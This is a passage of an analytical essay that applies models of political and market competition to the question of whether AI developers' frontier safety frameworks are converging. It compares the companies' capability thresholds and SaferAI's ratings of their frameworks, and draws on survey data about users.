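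The thresholds differ more in the weapon they require. A model that helped a student make a known poison for use against a few people might meet OpenAI's description. It would not meet Magic's, which requires an agent that could cause a pandemic, and probably not Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage.

Developers also measure the help against different baselines. Suppose a new model gives a chemistry student as much help as a rival's model already on sale. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI, so all of the help counts under either test. Meta asks what AI would "uniquely enable", which could exclude help available elsewhere, depending on how Meta reads "uniquely". Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, use similar language about novices, and reach opposite conclusions.

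Anthropic and OpenAI have also become more alike in their higher thresholds. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model met the higher threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

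OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so both OpenAI and Anthropic now focus on novel weapons. Anthropic also compares current risks with those in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI uses the same kind of fixed baseline, but from 2021. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, as OpenAI's already did. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it concentrates on these because the necessary information about nuclear weapons is classified and the materials are hard to get.

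It is unclear whether either company copied the other, and their wording is still changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that the company had recently updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

Those thresholds for automated AI research are much further apart. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer. Anthropic's threshold requires AI that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or evidence that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one year.

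A model could pass OpenAI's threshold well before it reached Anthropic's, but that does not make OpenAI's commitments stricter overall, because reaching High for AI research only requires tighter security. Anthropic's threshold calls for several additional measures, including a log of all critical AI development work, which the company would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic also accepts that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

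### Opposite moves on manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked the risk that models would become dangerously persuasive. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, leaving three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In September, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this risk, including studies with human participants.

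At the start of 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion in its framework and Google DeepMind did not. By the autumn they had swapped positions, in the space of five months, and were as far apart on this question as before. If they were competing for the same median chooser, at least one seems to have misjudged what that chooser wanted.

OpenAI then listed harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. The framework defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has made manipulation one of its critical capability levels, so a model that reached it would need additional safeguards.

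Both companies therefore now recognise manipulation as a severe risk, and they would score the same on a checklist of topics. But they disagree about whether to test for it before release. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its approach. Influence campaigns depend on how many people use a model and for what, and a developer cannot observe this before release. On this view, the companies differ at least partly over which method works, and the difference may not mean that one is less cautious.

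### Ratings of framework texts

Stringency is harder to compare than wording, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates all twelve texts by a single method. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rated them on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. The table gives the scores of five developers.

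| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest. G42 is third, with 24 percent, and eight of the twelve companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, score 20 percent or less. Companies with similarly low scores may still have different frameworks, since two companies can each meet a fifth of the criteria without meeting any of the same ones.

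The five developers in the table have fairly close scores on identifying and analysing risks, with gaps of 10 and 7 percentage points between the highest and lowest. The gap is 36 points on treatment and 37 on governance. The companies thus write about danger in similar ways but differ much more in the safeguards they describe and in who ensures the company applies them. Of the four areas, treatment is probably the closest to stringency, since most of the cost to a developer would come from safeguards.

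Even Anthropic and OpenAI are less alike than their overall scores suggest. Those scores are only one point apart, but Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance and OpenAI leads by 7 on analysis.

The study also calculates that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion. If all the frameworks were the same, this figure would equal the top company's score. It is 20 points higher because other companies do better than Anthropic, the top scorer, on many criteria. A company could therefore improve its framework a good deal by copying its rivals, but none had done so thoroughly by the end of 2025.

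These scores are an imperfect measure of stringency, partly because they reward good risk management, which may be cheap. A developer can raise its governance score at almost no cost by naming the person responsible for a risk, whereas delaying a release for three months is expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so one might treat G42's third place with some caution.

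Raters also disagree about the order. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI notes that Google DeepMind relies heavily on wording that leaves decisions to its own discretion, so a rater who gives more weight to firm wording will mark the company down more. The large gap between Anthropic and xAI would probably remain under a different method, but a one-point difference could easily disappear.

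The scores cover a single point in time, so they show how much the frameworks differed but not whether they were becoming more alike. They also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Changes to the texts since then give some evidence of movement, but it is much less precise than a second set of scores would be.

Anthropic has loosened some of its commitments. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. For a model that could help create novel biological weapons, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least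 as strong as its existing ones to more of the ways people might use such a model. A rater who counted the recommendation as Anthropic's commitment would judge the company much stricter than one who counted the plan.

Google DeepMind has moved the other way. The April 2026 version of its commitments raised a security standard and added the lower capability levels, so some models will now get attention earlier. Anthropic had been stricter, so the two companies' safeguards have probably become more similar.

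However, the gap on outside scrutiny has probably grown. Anthropic's policy now has detailed rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind still relies mostly on its own judgment and has limited accountability to outsiders.

### Which way the frameworks are moving

Frameworks across the industry have become more alike in the elements they include. Companies that had no framework in 2023 now have one, usually with most of the same elements. But the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have become slightly less alike since 2024, when they were already so similar that they had little room to converge.

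Developers' commitments have become somewhat more alike in meaning. The change is clearest for biological weapons, where Anthropic's higher threshold now resembles OpenAI's. The commitments still differ widely on AI research, and those on manipulation have little in common beyond the name of the risk.

Published commitments varied widely in stringency at the end of 2025, and it is uncertain whether the differences have narrowed since. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments have probably become more alike on safeguards but less alike on outside review. OpenAI's rewrite could change how the companies compare, particularly if it turns the costly monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August into commitments in its framework.

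The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that commitments are growing more alike. It is strongest for the frameworks' headings, which a developer can copy with almost no effort, and weakest for stringency, where moving toward a rival's position would require giving something up.

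## Is safety one scale?

Downs's prediction only makes sense if people want different amounts of safety. In the five-customer example, one customer wanted a framework at 0.1 and another wanted one at 0.9, so the developers competed for the median customer. But few customers would want a moderately dangerous AI model.

### Valence

Stokes (1963) raised this problem for Downs's theory early on, arguing in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* that American parties did not compete along anything like a single ideological dimension. Stokes distinguished position issues, on which voters want different policies, from valence issues, on which they all want the same thing and ask which party is more likely to provide it. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy as an example. The strength of the economy is a valence issue because every voter prefers a strong economy to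 a weak one, but whether to raise taxes and benefits or cut them is a position issue. Honesty and competence are also valences.

Later models combine the two. In a common version, chooser i's satisfaction with developer j is

u = v_j − (x_i − x_j)²

Here v_j is the developer's valence, x_j is its position and x_i is the chooser's ideal point. Valence counts equally for everyone, while the squared distance depends on the chooser. If safety were purely valence, everyone would pick the safer developer and the median would be irrelevant. Developers might still converge, but only because each had raised its safety as far as it could.

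When choosers care about both position and valence, even a small difference in valence upsets Downs's result. If both developers stand at 0.4, the median of the five customers at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and A has a valence advantage of 0.04, A gets all five customers. B can win the two strictest by moving to 0.5, but A can then follow and take them back. De Donder and Gallego (2017), in *Electoral Competition and Party Positioning*, explain that when rivals care only about winning, even a tiny advantage can leave no stable pair of positions, because the favoured party wants to match its opponent's position while the opponent wants to move away.

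Gouret (2024) points out in *Additive valence and the single-crossing property* that using squared distance matters more than it seems to. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, a single dividing point separates A's customers from B's. If it grew with the square root instead, a very strict customer might choose A even though some less strict customers chose B, because both developers would look almost equally loose to that customer and A would be better in other ways.

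*A model of candidate location when one candidate has a valence advantage* (Groseclose, 2001) studies candidates who care about policy as well as winning and are unsure where the median voter is. A small advantage moves the favoured candidate toward the centre and the other away from it. The weaker candidate would certainly lose if it copied its better-liked rival, so it has to hope that the median voter turns out to be on its side. The favoured candidate can reduce that risk by moving toward the centre. If its advantage becomes very large, it can move back toward the policy it prefers, but it remains the more moderate of the two.

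Some evidence from American congressional elections fits this, since electorally strong incumbents tend to be more moderate than weak ones. However, De Donder and Gallego note that Groseclose assumes without proof that a stable outcome exists. They also cite work suggesting that the weaker candidate retreats only if the median is much more uncertain than in American elections. In a model by Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2019), both parties stay at the median when the advantage is small, but the weaker party retreats to its core supporters when the advantage is moderate.

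If Groseclose's result applied to AI, the most trusted developer would have a fairly moderate framework and a less trusted one would have a more extreme framework. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, loosened some of its commitments in 2026. Groseclose's model predicts this for a favoured developer that starts on the strict side, but Downs's model predicts it for any developer that starts there, so the change is not evidence for one model over the other. It is also unclear which developer has the highest valence, because customers value a capable model as well as a trustworthy company.

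### Why caution can still be a position

As with the economy, people can agree on the goal and disagree about the means. Nobody wants a model that helps a terrorist make a virus. But the safeguards against this make a model refuse some harmless questions, delay its release and raise its price. They may also require the developer to keep the model's weights closed, though some customers would like to download them. People differ in how much of this they will accept.

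Some users clearly want less caution. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "I really hope Google crushes them", describes hostile replies to safety announcements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. One user complained that OpenAI's safeguards were excessive and made AI less safe. Angry replies are poor evidence of what customers in general want, and this complaint is partly about whether the safeguards work. Still, someone who finds them excessive and harmful would presumably choose a looser framework.

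Most parts of a safety framework involve both valence and position.

| Part of the framework | What nearly everyone wants | What people can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Clear definitions, honestly applied | How dangerous a model must be before restrictions begin |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | Whether to let anyone download the weights |
| Deployment safeguards | Filters that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones | How many harmless requests to refuse in order to stop a dangerous one |
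| Conditions for halting | A developer that keeps its word | How much risk justifies a delay |
| Testing | Tests that find what a model can really do | How long customers should wait for the results |
| Accountability | Truthful reports and competent reviewers | How much the developer may keep secret |

Anthropic, for example, redacts its risk reports to protect details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. Everyone wants the reports to be accurate, but a business partner and an outside researcher may disagree about what to redact.

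Downs's argument applies only to the disagreements in the last column. A developer that improves its filters can refuse fewer harmless requests while stopping as many dangerous ones, which pleases customers whether they prefer strict or relaxed filters. Competition over qualities like this should lead every developer to improve. But developers had not reached a common level by late 2025, when SaferAI's governance scores still varied widely.

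### Paying for safety

Safety may also be like crash protection in cars. Everyone would take the safer car at the same price, but if it cost more, some people would rather save the money. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that sell such a product. Each firm chooses its quality first, since that is slow to change, and then its price. Customers have the same tastes but different incomes, and the richer ones will pay more for quality.

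Suppose incomes run evenly from 1 to 3, having no product counts as a quality of 1, and the best possible quality is 2. With two firms, one chooses a quality of 2 and the other 1.25. The better product sells for about 0.63 to the richest five sixths of customers, and the other sells for 0.20 to the rest.

The model leaves out production costs, so the second firm could raise its quality to 1.75 for free. But the two products would then be such close substitutes that the second firm's price would fall to about 0.05 and its rival's to about 0.21. The second firm would lose about three quarters of its revenue, so it prefers to sell the worse product.

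By the same logic, one AI developer might sell a very safe model at a high price to banks and hospitals, while another sold a cheaper, less safe model to everybody else. Their safety commitments would not converge, even though every customer agreed that safer was better.

With a third firm, competition instead pushes all the firms to the top quality, their prices fall to zero and none makes a profit. Even a small cost of entry therefore keeps a third firm out. These results assume that the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. With a wider range, more than two products can survive, and Shaked and Sutton could not show whether the firms would still choose different qualities.

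Several companies train frontier models, so the two-firm case is a doubtful guide to AI. Developers can also avoid a price war in other ways, because their models differ in speed, ability and the tasks they do best. A company that stands out in one of these has less reason to stand out by being less safe.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that competition would make AI safer. In February 2026, it said it had published its framework partly to start a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. It hoped that such frameworks would become voluntary industry standards or influence the law. Its chief executive describes the aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

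This amounts to competition over valence. A developer that becomes safer without becoming more annoying to use attracts customers from across the scale, and its rivals have to match it. But if the improvement also makes the developer stricter than the median customer wants, Downs's model predicts that its rivals will stay where they are and gain customers.

One could therefore test the two ideas by watching how rivals respond when a developer makes a sacrifice for safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Within hours, according to InfoQ, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. However, proposing rules for everyone is a smaller sacrifice than delaying one's own model.

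Amodei also relies on more than competition. In September, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He thinks limiting the pace of AI progress will take coordination across the industry. If these measures reliably won customers, rivals would adopt them without requirements or coordination.

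Some critics think the race to the top makes the race for supremacy worse. Zarkesh (2026), a researcher who left Anthropic that summer, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that this happened there. If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

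Rivals can also follow a leader in lowering safety standards. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Frameworks would become more alike whether companies copied each other's stronger commitments or weaker ones.

### Several issues at once

Even if caution is a position, a framework takes a separate position on each of several dangers. Suppose three customers judge frameworks by how strict they are about biology and about hacking, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A bank wants 8 on both. A computer security firm wants 8 on biology but only 2 on hacking, because it needs help breaking into the systems it tests. A virus laboratory wants 2 on biology and 8 on hacking. Each customer prefers whichever framework is closer to its ideal point on a graph of the two scales.

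| Package (biology, hacking) | Distance from bank | Distance from security firm | Distance from laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (8, 8) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate (5, 5) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mixed (8, 5) | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |

The strict package has the median position on both issues, but it loses to the moderate one, which the security firm and the laboratory prefer. The moderate package loses to the mixed one, which the bank and the security firm prefer. The mixed package loses to the strict one, which the bank and the laboratory prefer. Two developers competing for these customers could therefore cycle through the three packages forever.

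No other package would end the cycle. The three ideal points form a triangle, and no package can be on all three of its sides, even if the sides are extended. A rival can therefore start from any package and move straight toward a side that the package is not on. The rival is then closer than the package is to both of the customers at the ends of that side, and they are a majority.

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how this could be avoided. An unbeatable package generally has to be one voter's ideal point, with all the other voters paired on exactly opposite sides of it (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). This almost never happens. Having more customers does not remove the problem, because a similar balance has to hold even when voters are spread continuously (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar 1980, *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*).

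Without that balance, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any package to almost any other, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped positions on manipulation in 2025. One would expect such swaps from rivals caught in such a cycle, but a single swap is very weak evidence.

The strict package would be stable if developers changed their policy on only one danger at a time, because no change to biology alone or hacking alone would win over two of the three customers. Miller describes the same effect in legislatures that vote on one issue at a time. They can settle at the median on each issue, even though some other package would beat the result.

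### Why rivals may still end up near the centre

Competition can still confine developers to a limited set of packages even when endless cycles are possible. One package "covers" another if it beats that package and everything that package beats. A developer has no reason to offer a covered package, because the one that covers it would do at least as well against any rival. In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986), McKelvey later showed that competition between two candidates leads to the uncovered set, the packages that no other package covers. This set surrounds a generalised version of the median.

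Miller explains how to limit the size of the set of uncovered packages. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. All uncovered packages are within four times the yolk's radius of its centre. In the three-customer example, the radius is about 1.8, so the limit is about 7 points, which rules out nothing inside the triangle. But Miller expects the yolk to be fairly small in most cases. With a radius of 0.3, all uncovered packages would be within 1.2 points of the centre.

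A small yolk also makes it hard for voting to move outcomes outward. A package loses to any rival that is closer to the centre by more than twice the yolk's radius, so reaching an extreme position would take many votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller likewise conclude that voting moves outcomes toward the centre much more easily than away from it.

Adding uncertainty about the voters gives a more exact prediction. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) considers two parties that promise to redistribute money among groups of voters. If the parties could predict every vote, any plan could be beaten, because a rival could take a little from one voter, share it among the others and win all their votes. But voters also care about things that the parties cannot observe well, such as the candidates' personalities. A slightly better offer then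 makes a voter only slightly more likely to switch, and with enough of this uncertainty, both parties choose the same plan.

That plan favours the groups whose members are most likely to switch. If all voters are equally likely to switch, the plan maximises their total satisfaction. If satisfaction falls with the square of distance, as in the valence formula, the equivalent for AI developers is an average of the customers' ideal points.

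The average for the bank, the security firm and the laboratory is 6 on both issues, while the median is 8. If the security firm counted twice as much because it was more willing to switch suppliers, the developers would converge at 6.5 on biology and 5 on hacking. A customer whose software worked with only one developer's models would have little influence on either framework, however strong its views.

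However, De Donder and Gallego report that the stable point can disappear when voters are too predictable, and that real parties do not converge as the model predicts.

They also describe a model by Norman Schofield that again includes valence. In this model, the parties will not all stay at the average of voters' ideal points if 2β(1 − 2ρ)σ² is greater than the number of issues. Here β is how much voters care about policy, ρ is the share of the vote that the party with the lowest valence would get if every party were at the average, and σ² is the total variance of voters' ideal points across all issues.

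For the three customers, σ² is 16. If β is 0.1 and the three developers have equal valence, ρ is one third and the figure is about 1.1, so all three developers could stay at the average. If their valences were 0, 1 and 2, the developer with the lowest valence would get only 9 percent of the customers at the average. The figure would rise to 2.6, above the limit of 2 for two issues, and that developer would do better with a different framework.

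## Customers in place of voters

Hotelling's model described shoppers choosing between sellers, so the Downs prediction does not fail just because AI developers have customers instead of voters. If two developers charged the same fixed price and customers had nowhere else to go, competition would make their safety frameworks converge, as it does party platforms. But developers set their own prices, most have more than one rival, and one customer may spend a million times as much as another. Some of these differences keep developers from converging, and others change the position they converge on.

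### Prices

Moving closer to a rival wins customers, but it also makes the two products easier to substitute for each other, so both sellers have to cut their prices. d'Aspremont and colleagues modeled both effects on a version of Hotelling's street where a customer's travel cost rises with the square of the distance. The sellers choose their positions first, then their prices. If the street has length 1, production is free and each seller stands a distance a from its own end, both charge t(1 − 2a), where t measures how much customers mind distance. The table gives the results for t = 1, with customers spread evenly.

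| Positions | Price | Profit of each seller | Average distance to a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Neither seller would gain by moving from its end of the street if the other stayed put. If the seller at 0 moved to 0.25 while its rival stayed at 1, its share of the customers would rise from 50 to 54 percent. But the rival would cut its price to 0.69, the seller that moved could charge only 0.81, and its profit would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. From any other pair of positions, each seller gains by moving away from its rival, so they end up at opposite ends. Customers then travel as far on average as if both sellers were in the middle, and they pay more.

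Applied to AI, this would mean that one developer had the strictest possible framework and another had the loosest. The actual frameworks are not that far apart. SaferAI's overall ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for many of the same business customers, differed by one point at the end of 2025.

The result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. *Hotelling Type Duopoly and Oligopoly* calls the squared travel cost "artificial" and prefers a model in which customers buy less as the price rises. d'Aspremont and colleagues themselves found that no stable prices exist under another cost curve that steepens with distance. Xefteris (2013), in *Hotelling was Right*, proved that Hotelling's original version, with cost proportional to distance, has an equilibrium in which both sellers choose the same spot.

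Sellers can also choose the same position without starting a price war if customers care about other differences between them. *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* (de Palma, Thisse and colleagues, 1985) showed that when customers' tastes vary enough, any number of firms will gather at the centre and still charge more than their costs. A small price cut then attracts only those customers who were nearly indifferent between the products.

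AI assistants seem to differ in this way. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Anthropic's Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of them but accounted for a third of the coding tasks. Someone who prefers Claude for programming may stay even if a rival with a similar framework is slightly cheaper.

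Irmen and Thisse, in *Competition in Multi-Characteristics Spaces*, found that when two firms choose several product features, they differ as much as they can on the one that matters most to customers, if it matters enough, and match on all the others. *The Max Min Principle of Product Differentiation* reports the same pattern with two features. If customers care far more about what a model can do than about its developer's safety framework, developers should specialise in different tasks and adopt similar frameworks. This is the best argument from pricing models for expecting safety commitments to converge.

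### Three or more developers

Eaton and Lipsey (1972), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, concluded that when prices are fixed, sellers all gather in one place only if there are two of them. The table shows the stable patterns on a street with evenly spread customers, as restated by Osborne and Pitchik (1984) in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*.

| Sellers | Stable positions |
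|---|---|
| 2 | Both at 1/2 |
| 3 | None |
| 4 | Two at 1/4, two at 3/4 |
| 5 | Two at 1/6, one at 1/2, two at 5/6 |

The seller nearest each end always ends up at the same spot as its neighbour, because it gains customers by moving inward until they meet. With three sellers, this would bring all of them to one spot, where each would have a third of the customers. But any of them could then take nearly half by moving slightly to one side.

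Four developers could therefore settle into two pairs half the scale apart, with matching frameworks within each pair. Someone who compared only the two strict developers would wrongly conclude that Downs's prediction had come true.

Even these patterns depend on how customers are spread along the scale. If a graph of their numbers forms a smooth dome, highest near the middle, five or more sellers have no stable set of positions. Osborne and Pitchik therefore let sellers choose their positions at random. With three sellers and evenly spread customers, in one solution each seller picks any point between 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability. In another, one seller always stands in the centre and gets about 40 percent of the customers, while the other two usually choose points near 1/4 or 3/4 and get about 30 percent each.

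A developer that relied on its own private market research could look random to its rivals, although no company would choose a safety framework at random. As the number of sellers grows, they spread out along the street in the same way as the customers.

Adding prices gives a mixture of these results. *Hotelling Games with Three, Four, and More Players* uses the squared travel cost for up to nine firms and finds that they neither gather in one place nor spread all the way to the ends. The outermost firms charge the most and the central ones the least. With more than three firms, the products differ by almost the ideal amount for society. If AI followed this pattern, developers with unusually strict or unusually loose safety commitments would charge more than those in between.

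The models predict convergence in a market with two sellers but not in one with three, and it is not obvious how many the AI market has. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of the users in Zou's survey and Google's Gemini for 25 percent, which is close to a market of two. For coding, ChatGPT had 39 percent of the tasks, Claude 33 percent and Gemini 15 percent, which is closer to a market of three. Each developer has one safety framework for both markets, so it is unclear which prediction applies.

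The two leaders are also unequal, which can keep them from settling on positions. Eiselt's *A Hotelling Model with Differential Weights and Moving Costs* gives one of two shops more pull than the other, perhaps because it is larger. The large shop does best right beside the small one, where it gets every customer, so the small shop keeps moving away. If the large shop has twice the pull, the small one ends up jumping between two spots, one a third of the way from each end, and the large one follows it every time. The shops stop moving only if a move would cost at least as much as it would bring in from new customers.

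### New entrants

Existing developers may also keep their safety commitments different from each other's because they expect a new competitor. Palfrey (1984), in *Spatial Equilibrium with Entry*, studied two established parties that choose positions knowing that a third will then enter wherever it can get the most votes. The two established parties stay apart, and the third usually loses.

If customers are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, the two established rivals stand at 0.25 and 0.75. A newcomer at the centre would get 25 percent of customers and leave each rival with 37.5 percent. If the rival at 0.25 moved to 0.4 to win more of the centre, the newcomer would enter just below 0.4 and take nearly 40 percent. The rival would then have a competitor on each side and keep only 17.5 percent.

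Osborne (2000, *Entry-Deterring Policy Differentiation by Electoral Candidates*) objects that politicians do not simply want as many votes as possible. A candidate who moves toward one opponent might gain votes but help another opponent even more, and so lose an election they would have won. When candidates care about winning and know the voters' views, the slightest gap between two of them keeps a third out, so they have no reason to stay far apart. But if they are unsure enough of the voters' views, there is again an equilibrium in which two candidates stay apart and the third either stays out or enters between them.

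Osborne's objection is much weaker for companies, because a developer in second place is better off with 30 percent of the market than with 20 percent. Palfrey's model may therefore describe AI developers better than it describes parties. However, training a frontier model is so expensive that established developers may not expect a newcomer to fill every gap they leave.

### Customers who can leave

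Customers can also choose none of the frontier developers. One alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can remove many of its safeguards, so it belongs near the loose end of the scale.

Suppose an open-weight model stays at 0, customers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two commercial developers compete at equal prices. Both developers settle at 2/3. Everyone below 1/3 uses the open model, and the two developers split the rest equally. Neither can gain customers by moving. A developer that became stricter would have fewer customers. One that became looser would still have a third, because it would lose as many to its commercial rival as it won from the open model.

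The commercial developers meet at the median of the customers who remain. In this model, a loose alternative makes these developers stricter because it draws away the customers who want the loosest commitments. If very cautious customers could also leave, by using no AI, the developers would meet at 1/2 again.

This depends on why people leave. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) treats an open-weight model as a realistic substitute if its benchmark scores are within 20 percent of those of the best commercial models, on the assumption that companies will accept slightly less accuracy in return for lower costs, better security and easier integration. In some industries they may not have to give up any accuracy. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found open-weight models competitive or leading in several areas of banking.

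Some American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap.

None of these reasons involves wanting weaker safeguards. If companies leave mainly to save money, they may come from every part of the scale, so the median of the remaining customers might not move. To win them back, a developer would do better to cut its prices than to loosen its safety framework.

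### Whose money counts

An election counts each voter once, but a company's income depends on how much each customer spends. Suppose that, of the five customers at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the one at 0.1 spends $5 million and the others spend $1 million each. The customer at 0.1 provides more than half of the $9 million, so two developers competing for revenue would both move to 0.1, although the other four customers want something stricter. This outcome fits the Downs prediction only if customers are weighted by their spending.

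Most users of AI assistants pay nothing. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, according to 9to5Mac, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Those who have a paid plan may not have chosen it. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provided 72 percent of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 21 percent for ChatGPT. Microsoft may therefore have more reason to appeal to the median purchasing department than to the median user.

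Developers also depend on investors. In *Golden Rule* (1995), the political scientist Thomas Ferguson argued that American parties compete mainly for the support of large business investors, because campaigns are expensive and ordinary voters cannot easily organise or inform themselves. Parties offer voters a choice only on questions that divide these investors. If the investors all agree, neither party will take the other side, even if it is popular.

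Training frontier models costs more than any campaign, so the comparison is worth taking seriously. If every major investor in AI opposed long delays, no developer might offer a firm pledge to pause, even if most customers wanted one. The frameworks would then be alike on this point because of investors' preferences, not the median customer's. But investors need not all oppose long delays. Those who feared that an accident could destroy the value of their shares would want some caution.

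Skilled staff are scarce too, and they sometimes want tighter limits than customers do. In 2018, Google employees revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that Google decided not to renew the contract and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The Pentagon was satisfied and wanted more, but Google could not easily replace the engineers.

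### What buyers compare

A safety framework can attract customers only if they consider it when choosing a model, and studies of what buyers want give little sign that they do. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tool that helps Dutch government organisations choose a language model. The tool compares models on quality, bias, cost and honesty, using values that an advisory board identified. The better models tended to cost more, and no model was best at everything. The study also recommends considering environmental impact and openness about training data. A buyer could use the tool and follow this advice without learning when the developer would halt a dangerous model.

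*Meta-Benchmarks* proposes something similar for banks, with scores for areas such as IT management and regulatory compliance. Purchasing departments have good reasons to look at these areas first, because a bank that chooses a model with a poor grasp of financial regulation will suffer directly, whereas a weak threshold for biological weapons will probably never affect it.

Individual users care about privacy. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, the company trained its models on them, or answers contained sponsored content. People would pay the most to keep humans from reading their conversations, about $11.20 a month. Giving customers this privacy could make a developer less safe, since human reviewers can help catch people who are misusing a model.

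The survey also asked which companies people trusted to handle their information responsibly. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent put Claude higher, as did 66 percent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet Claude was far behind both in use, so this kind of trust does not decide most people's choice.

Zou, of the company Profound, concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience. In a survey, 76 percent of people who used Claude ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who knew of it but did not use it. But people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

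Trust may matter more for whether people buy AI at all. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay to have AI take over various tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to offer a monthly payment, but among those who offered one, trust did not predict the amount. If safety commitments raise trust in AI generally, they may bring new customers to the whole industry. The developer that made the commitments would get only some of those customers, so it would have less reason to bear the cost alone.

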